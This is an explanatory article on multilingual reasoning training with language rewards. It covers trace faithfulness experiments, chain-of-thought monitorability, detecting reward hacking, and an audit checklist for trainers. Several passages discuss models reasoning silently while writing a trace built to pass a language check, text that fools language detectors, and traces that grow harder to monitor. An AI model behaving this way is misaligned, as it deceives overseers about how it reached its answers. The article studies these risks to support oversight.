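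In their own experiment, Von Rad and colleagues used GRPO to reward models for answering the same factual question correctly in 12 languages. Afterwards the models' neurons were less specialised by language, which suggests more sharing across languages. But the task was recalling facts, not multi-step reasoning, and they describe the neuron measure as correlational.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Fan and colleagues' measurements, because LANG could have changed how its models work, and the Hindi result comes from models without that training. But the fact that the decoded tokens are Korean doesn't establish that the reasoning is in Korean.

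Much of the mathematics is the same in every language. After "3 × 3 =", the next token is 9 in Korean, English or Hindi. The language shows mostly in the words around the calculation, such as "therefore" and "divisor". A high rate of Korean could mean only that the model settles on Korean connecting words early.

The hidden state can also hold several things at once, such as the idea of multiplying and the instruction to write in Korean. A language reward makes Korean tokens more likely, and training could do this by adding a push towards Korean in an early layer. Because each layer adds to the state, the push would persist through the later layers. The logit lens would then show Korean at every layer even if the multiplication worked identically in all languages.

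Early layers are an even weaker source, because the final conversion is designed for the last layer's state and may produce noise when applied to the first few layers.

The decoding shows which words an intermediate state is close to. It can provide evidence against a crude version of the translation story, in which the state resembles English until the last layers, but it can't show which steps produced the answer. To test that, researchers would have to change the hidden state and observe the effect. For example, if they replaced the state for a Korean step with the state from the same step in English, and the Korean solution continued correctly, that would suggest that the model uses a computation shared between the languages and words the result in Korean.

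### What happens when researchers swap the traces

Another approach is to change the written trace and see whether the answer changes. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave each model a question in one language with a trace it had written for the same question in another, and asked for the final answer.

On the MGSM word problems, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved about 88% of the Chinese questions with its own Chinese traces, but only 40% with Telugu ones. Its accuracy on Telugu questions rose from roughly 30% to 87% with Chinese traces. The model could evidently solve most of the Chinese questions, but it often failed when given a poor trace. The written text therefore affected its answers, whatever happens in the hidden layers.

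The language mattered as well as the content. Translating Swahili or Telugu traces into English usually made them more useful to the model, even though machine translation shouldn't add mathematics. With the same Swahili traces, the model solved 33% of the problems when the questions were in English and 26% when they were in Swahili.

Zhao and colleagues also damaged the traces by either removing the last third or changing a number in the final sentence. The table shows how much accuracy a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 lost, as a share of its original accuracy.

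| Language | Lost after removing the last third | Lost after changing the number | Answers that repeat the wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27% | 16% | 12% |
| German | 35% | 65% | 43% |
| Chinese | 16% | 71% | 59% |
| Thai | 25% | 75% | 61% |
| Swahili | 43% | 73% | 60% |

This model relied on the last line much more in other languages than in English. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reliance on the trace is generally greater outside English, but the pattern depends on the model. Two smaller distilled models lost 84% and 87% of their English accuracy when the number changed, about as much as in most other languages. A 70-billion-parameter model was least affected in Chinese. (In Telugu, removing the last third of the trace more than doubled the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy, so the end of its reasoning was doing harm.)

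A model can also rely on a trace without reasoning soundly. Suppose we change the last line of a correct trace about 196 from "3 × 3 = 9" to "3 × 3 = 8", and the model answers 8. The answer depends on the trace, but the model has copied an incorrect product. By this measure, a model that copies the error looks more faithful than one that corrects it.

Qwen3-32B behaved differently. It lost at least 72% of its accuracy in every language when the last third was missing, but far less when only the number changed, and it seldom repeated the wrong number. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it had seen the test problems before. That doesn't fit well with the large drop in accuracy, because the model should still be able to give a memorised answer without the last third. Perhaps the last third contains the answer several times, so changing one copy leaves the others.

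These tests show that reasoning traces in languages other than English often influence the answer. None of the tests compares models trained with and without a language reward, and MGSM as used here has no Korean questions. It is still unknown whether traces also influence the answer in a model trained with the three-check reward.

### What this means for people who oversee a model

Some people read traces to learn whether a model is working as intended, and some developers have a second model read them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

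The language requirement helps readers catch faults that are visible in the text. A Korean teacher would see at once that 2 + 7 = 9 is not a way to count divisors, even though the program gave it full marks. The requirement helps the teacher much less when a trace looks sound but played no part in the answer.

Reading traces is still worthwhile. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors given the trace do better than monitors given only a model's actions, and that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. If a reward lets explanations shrink to a few words, as in Meta's experiment, useful evidence is lost.

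OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make traces less informative. Models' ability to solve problems without written working improved as base models got better at predicting text, and reinforcement learning can increase their ability to control what goes into the trace when asked. OpenAI calls both imperfect proxies, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

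The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar view from the institute's own tests, reporting that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the team expected. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

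Counting the divisors of 196 takes such a student well under six minutes. A frontier model could probably count them without writing out its working, then attach any Korean explanation to the answer. Most models trained with language rewards in the published experiments are far smaller, so they may rely more on their written working.

Neither OpenAI nor the AI Security Institute isolates the effect of a language reward, but it could matter. A reward for correct answers treats two traces with the same answer alike, whereas a language check can give one of them 0 because of how its working is written. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leaks of the trace into grading among the possible threats to monitoring. A language check deliberately grades the trace, though only on its language.

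Checking the language of a trace is much milder than punishing a model for what it admits. A model that admits in its Korean trace to copying the answer passes the language check as easily as one that doesn't, so the check gives it no direct incentive to hide anything. The larger worry is that a model that reasons best in English, or in no language, could learn to reason silently and write a Korean account to satisfy the check. It would get the same reward whether or not it used the Korean text to reach its answer.

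Practice at controlling the language of a trace might also make a model better at controlling its content, but this is speculation, and even the evidence on control in general is mixed. In earlier tests, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their traces and that more training after the initial stage made them worse at it. Its November 2026 study found that reinforcement learning can make them better at it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the link between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the test.

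In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers consider how their training decisions, which would include adding a language reward, affect the usefulness of traces for oversight. An overseer who reads Korean can sensibly treat a bad step in the trace as a real warning, and a flawless trace as evidence that a valid argument exists, without assuming that the model used it.

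## How can a trainer tell a real gain from a gamed check?

A rising reward shows only that more responses pass the checks. The responses may have improved, or the model may have learned to write text that the checks wrongly accept. A trainer can tell the difference with a separate evaluation, provided it doesn't have the same flaws as the checks.

Fan and colleagues used langdetect in LANG's training reward and measured language consistency by the same criterion, so the evaluation isn't independent of the reward. Suppose a trained model answers 100 Thai questions. It reasons in Thai for 80 of them, in English for five, and in a mix of Thai and English that langdetect labels as Thai for the other 15. Language consistency would be 95% by both the reward and the evaluation, although only 80 of the traces are in Thai.

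Nothing suggests that LANG's models did this, but their near-perfect consistency scores are weak evidence that they didn't. Comparing LANG with GRPO plus a language reward is more reliable, because both models trained against langdetect and its mistakes should inflate both scores, unless the hints changed how often the model mixed languages. Comparisons with untrained models are less reliable, because only the trained models could have learned the detector's weaknesses.

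Training can make a detector's rare mistakes common, so its error rate on ordinary text isn't enough to tell whether a gain is real. In *MMATH*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) checked 100 random samples by hand and found that 95% of fastText's language labels were correct. That accuracy is reasonable for comparing existing models, but a model rewarded based on fastText's labels could produce far more of the text that fastText mislabels.

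### Checking the language a second way

The easiest test is to score the saved responses again with a different detector. For LANG's MMATH responses, fastText is an obvious choice because the MMATH paper used it. But like the first detector, fastText relies on short runs of characters and can give a whole text a single label, so both might mislabel the same jumbled text.

Scoring smaller pieces of text may help more than changing the language detector. Wang and colleagues suggest that M-Thinker's reasoning often contained Chinese and English words partly because its reward checked the language of each response only as a whole. The reasoning and the answer also need separate scores, as in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). By contrast, *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) gives each response one label,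 which can't show whether a language mismatch is in the reasoning or the answer.

A language model can act as a blind judge, estimating how much of a trace is in each language without access to the detector's result. Li and colleagues, who followed Qwen3 models through several stages of training, used one to confirm that their released models reasoned in English. The judge labelled 98.4% of the sampled Spanish, French and Arabic traces as English and the rest as mixed. This rules out one explanation for a score of zero, that the detector fails to recognise the requested language.

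A judge might still accept broken Thai as Thai. Native readers can tell whether the text makes sense, and a trainer could ask them to restate a step in their own words or find a planted error. The readers shouldn't know which traces come from the trained model.

### Counting the responses that pass everything

A joint measure counts a response only if it meets several conditions at once. Fan and colleagues count responses that are both correct and in the language of the question, a measure they credit to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolyMath*. They apply it to the MMATH problems too, although Luo and colleagues originally reported accuracy and language consistency separately. Li and colleagues add a third condition:

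joint success = 1 if the response is correct, in the requested language and finished; otherwise 0

A model can score high on accuracy and still fail the other conditions completely. With 16 attempts per problem, the released Qwen3-8B model solved 94.3% of the Swedish problems at least once, but none of its correct solutions had reasoning in Swedish.

Separate averages for correctness and language don't determine the share of responses that pass both checks. If a share *a* of responses is correct and a share *b* is in the right language, the share that is both can range from max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) to the smaller of *a* and *b*. The released Qwen3-4B model had 76.2% correct and 39.8% in the right language, so between 16.0% and 39.8% of its responses could be both.

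Multiplying the averages assumes that the conditions are independent. The table compares the product with the measured joint rate, averaged over Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

| Model | Correct | Right language | Finished | Product | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 95.3% | 28.9% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after imitating solutions | 61.4% | 99.4% | 78.9% | 48.2% | 60.2% |
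| Qwen3-4B, after additive and gated rewards | 60.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 59.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitating solutions | 66.0% | 99.7% | 81.8% | 53.8% | 65.1% |

The product is about 12 points too low in the second row because an unfinished response usually has no answer and already counts as wrong. Suppose six of ten responses are correct, eight finish, and the two unfinished ones are among the four wrong ones. All six correct responses finished, so the joint rate is 60%. Multiplying 60% by 80% gives 48% because it counts the unfinished responses against the model twice.

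This mistake could make a training method look successful. Going by the products, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's joint rate by 11.5 points, from 48.2% to 59.7%, but the measured joint rate fell by 0.2 points.

An average over languages can also hide failures in some of them. The released Qwen3-4B has a joint rate of 28.6%, but almost all of its passes are in Chinese and Russian, and its rate in Spanish, French and Arabic is close to zero.

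### Why measure whether responses finish?

After Qwen3-4B learned to imitate solutions in six languages, the share of its non-English responses that failed to finish rose from 4.7% to 21.1%, while the English share fell from 6.8% to 3.2%. Most of the increase came from responses that got stuck in loops. In Arabic, the looping share rose by 25.9 percentage points, while the share that ran out of space without looping rose by only 2.0 points.

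The translated training data may not be the cause of the loops. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on English solutions only, and its loops increased by 8.0 points in Chinese and 14.9 in Russian, the two languages in which the released model already reasoned when asked to. Loops hardly increased in Spanish, French or Arabic, where the model still reasoned in English. So the loops seem to accompany non-English reasoning after this kind of training.

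Requiring a response to finish barely changes the joint rate, because most unfinished responses are wrong anyway. A separate score for finishing is still useful for diagnosing a drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 14.8 points while unfinished responses rose by 16.4, and it didn't recover when reinforcement learning removed the loops that had kept responses from finishing. The model must therefore have been looping mostly on problems it would have got wrong anyway.

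Loops also waste computation. After the imitation stage, only 24.0% of the tokens the model generated for Arabic problems belonged to successful solutions, compared with 45.9% for English problems. Reinforcement learning then raised the number of joint successes per token in the five languages from 62% of the English figure to 87%. Li and colleagues' headline figure of 102% adjusts for the extra tokens that some languages need for the same text, but users charged by the token still pay for them.

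The repetition score Fan and colleagues use, with the settings they report, is the share of a response's tokens that occur more than once after the mathematics is removed. Any long text reuses common words, so this score tends to rise with length even when the response isn't stuck in a loop.

Li and colleagues' compression test separates the cases better. In their example, the cutoff is 0.85. Ordinary traces score between 0.58 and 0.76, while a looping French trace scores 0.87 and an Arabic one 0.99. As with language detectors, a trainer who puts a repetition check in the reward, as *R3S* does, needs a different repetition check for evaluation.

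### When the problem and the instruction use different languages

A Spanish-speaking student might paste in an exercise written in English and ask for the working in Spanish. Li and colleagues tested such requests with 30 problems in English, each followed by an instruction to reason in another language, and sampled four responses per problem. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B's reasoning was in the requested language.

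| Stage | Chinese | Spanish | French | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| After imitating solutions | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| After additive and gated rewards | 0.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 9.2% |

When the problem was also in the requested language, both trained versions complied at least 98.4% of the time, so they were mostly following the problem's language rather than the instruction. They could still do the mathematics, and after the imitation stage the model solved between 47% and 59% of these problems, depending on the requested language.

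The reward in LANG would not correct this. Its language check compares the response with the language of the question, which is only a proxy for the language the reader wants. A model that obeyed the student and reasoned in Spanish would therefore get 0, while one that ignored the student and reasoned in English could get 1. To reward models for following such requests, a trainer would have to include training questions paired with a request for a different language, and check the response against the requested language.

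### Gains in one place and losses in another

A model can also improve at the training task while losing other abilities. Dobler and colleagues found that puzzle training made three Qwen3 models worse at hard mathematics. The table shows the change in their scores, in percentage points, averaged over 11 training languages. Each model trained in one language at a time, with a reward that favored English reasoning.

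| Model | Easy problems, training language | Hard problems, training language | Hard problems, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.2 | −12.0 | −14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | −15.7 | −20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.9 | −14.1 | −18.1 |

A trainer who tested these models only on easy problems would see a small improvement. The losses seem to affect skills from earlier training, because the base versions of these models, which hadn't had that training, gained 6.5 to 17.2 points on hard problems in the training language.

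Some losses depended on the training language. After training on Swahili or Telugu puzzles, the three models got much worse at unseen tasks with English content, such as sorting words or counting letters, but kept their performance in the training language. Training in the other languages, or in all 11 together, didn't have this effect. On average across all nine models in the study, Swahili training raised English scores on unseen puzzle tasks by 6.0 points, which hides these losses.

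The language reward mattered in a few cases. Gemma-3-1B trained on Swahili and Gemma-3-4B trained on Bengali both got worse at easy mathematics when the reward favored the training language, and improved when it favored English. When the researchers swapped Swahili and Bengali between the models, neither model showed such a loss. This would be hard to predict without testing each combination of model and language.

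The models did get better at the puzzles they trained on, so these losses aren't reward hacking. But the losses are a reason to test on other tasks too, even when the checks work perfectly.

### Can another model spot the gaming?

Reading thousands of traces takes people too long, so trainers might use a language model to look for reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined examples from 11 public datasets and tested six models as detectors on 5,021 responses. Each model read the task and the response, then estimated the probability that the response was a hack.

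The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean response. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.962, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 0.960. GPT-5 Nano scored 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35.3% of the clean responses.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. Gemini wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses and classified 93.4% of all responses correctly. If half of the test responses were hacks, it must have caught about 89% of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training responses are hacks. At the same rates, Gemini would catch 89 of them and wrongly flag about 218 clean responses, so only 29% of its flags would be right. The flags would still be useful, because a person would have about 307 responses to read instead of 10,000.

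The four strongest detectors with full results were also 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on two datasets of long trajectories in which models used tools than on the other datasets. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in several ways, so tool use may not be the cause.

The team trained a small Qwen model as a detector on five of six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this so that each dataset was held out once. The score improved on five of the held-out datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other, which contains short tasks with an exploitable scoring rule. A detector trained on known tricks may therefore miss a new one.

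None of the benchmark's six categories covers text that fools a language detector. The closest category, gaming the style of the output, so far contains only padding. A trainer would have to test a detector on examples such as the Thai jumble before relying on it to catch such text.

### An audit a trainer could run

The following steps would catch most of the problems described here. They need saved rollouts from throughout the run, not just the final model.

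1. Log the format, answer and language results separately for each language, along with the joint rate and the share of unfinished responses. If 40% of answers are correct throughout and the share in the right language rises from 25% to 75%, the conjunctive reward rises from about 10% to 30%, assuming the two are independent. The separate logs would show that the model hasn't got any better at mathematics.

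2. Record what share of the reward goes to wrong answers. With an additive reward, compare it with the share that accuracy alone would produce, since hard problems naturally give a high figure. With a conjunctive reward the share should be zero, so grade a sample of rewarded responses again with a different answer checker. This would catch wrong answers that fool the original checker, such as the gibberish that passed a learned judge in an earlier experiment.

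3. Score the saved responses with a second language detector, sentence by sentence, and read those close to the pass mark or on which the detectors disagree. This would catch mixed text and padding. Read some random responses as well, because langdetect can be almost certain about a mixed text, and a model judge can help choose further samples.

4. Test languages and tasks that were not in the training data, and include problems whose language differs from the requested one. This would catch lost abilities and narrow habits. LANG does well on part of this test. On MMATH, the 7B model's advantage over GRPO with a language reward was 2.7 points in four languages outside the training data and 2.1 in the six it trained on. The test problems need checking too. When experts reviewed GPT-4o's translations for PolyMath, they found errors of content in 15% to 20% of the Swahili problems above the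 easiest level, but in less than 2% of the French ones.

5. Repeat the training with several random seeds. This would catch gains that come from a lucky run, which neither Li and colleagues nor Dobler and colleagues could rule out with one seed per run. Sampling more responses from one trained model doesn't solve this, and 16 attempts at the same problem aren't 16 independent tests either. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gain of 2.3 points, like the one from LANG's hints, could easily be chance. With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 1.3 points.
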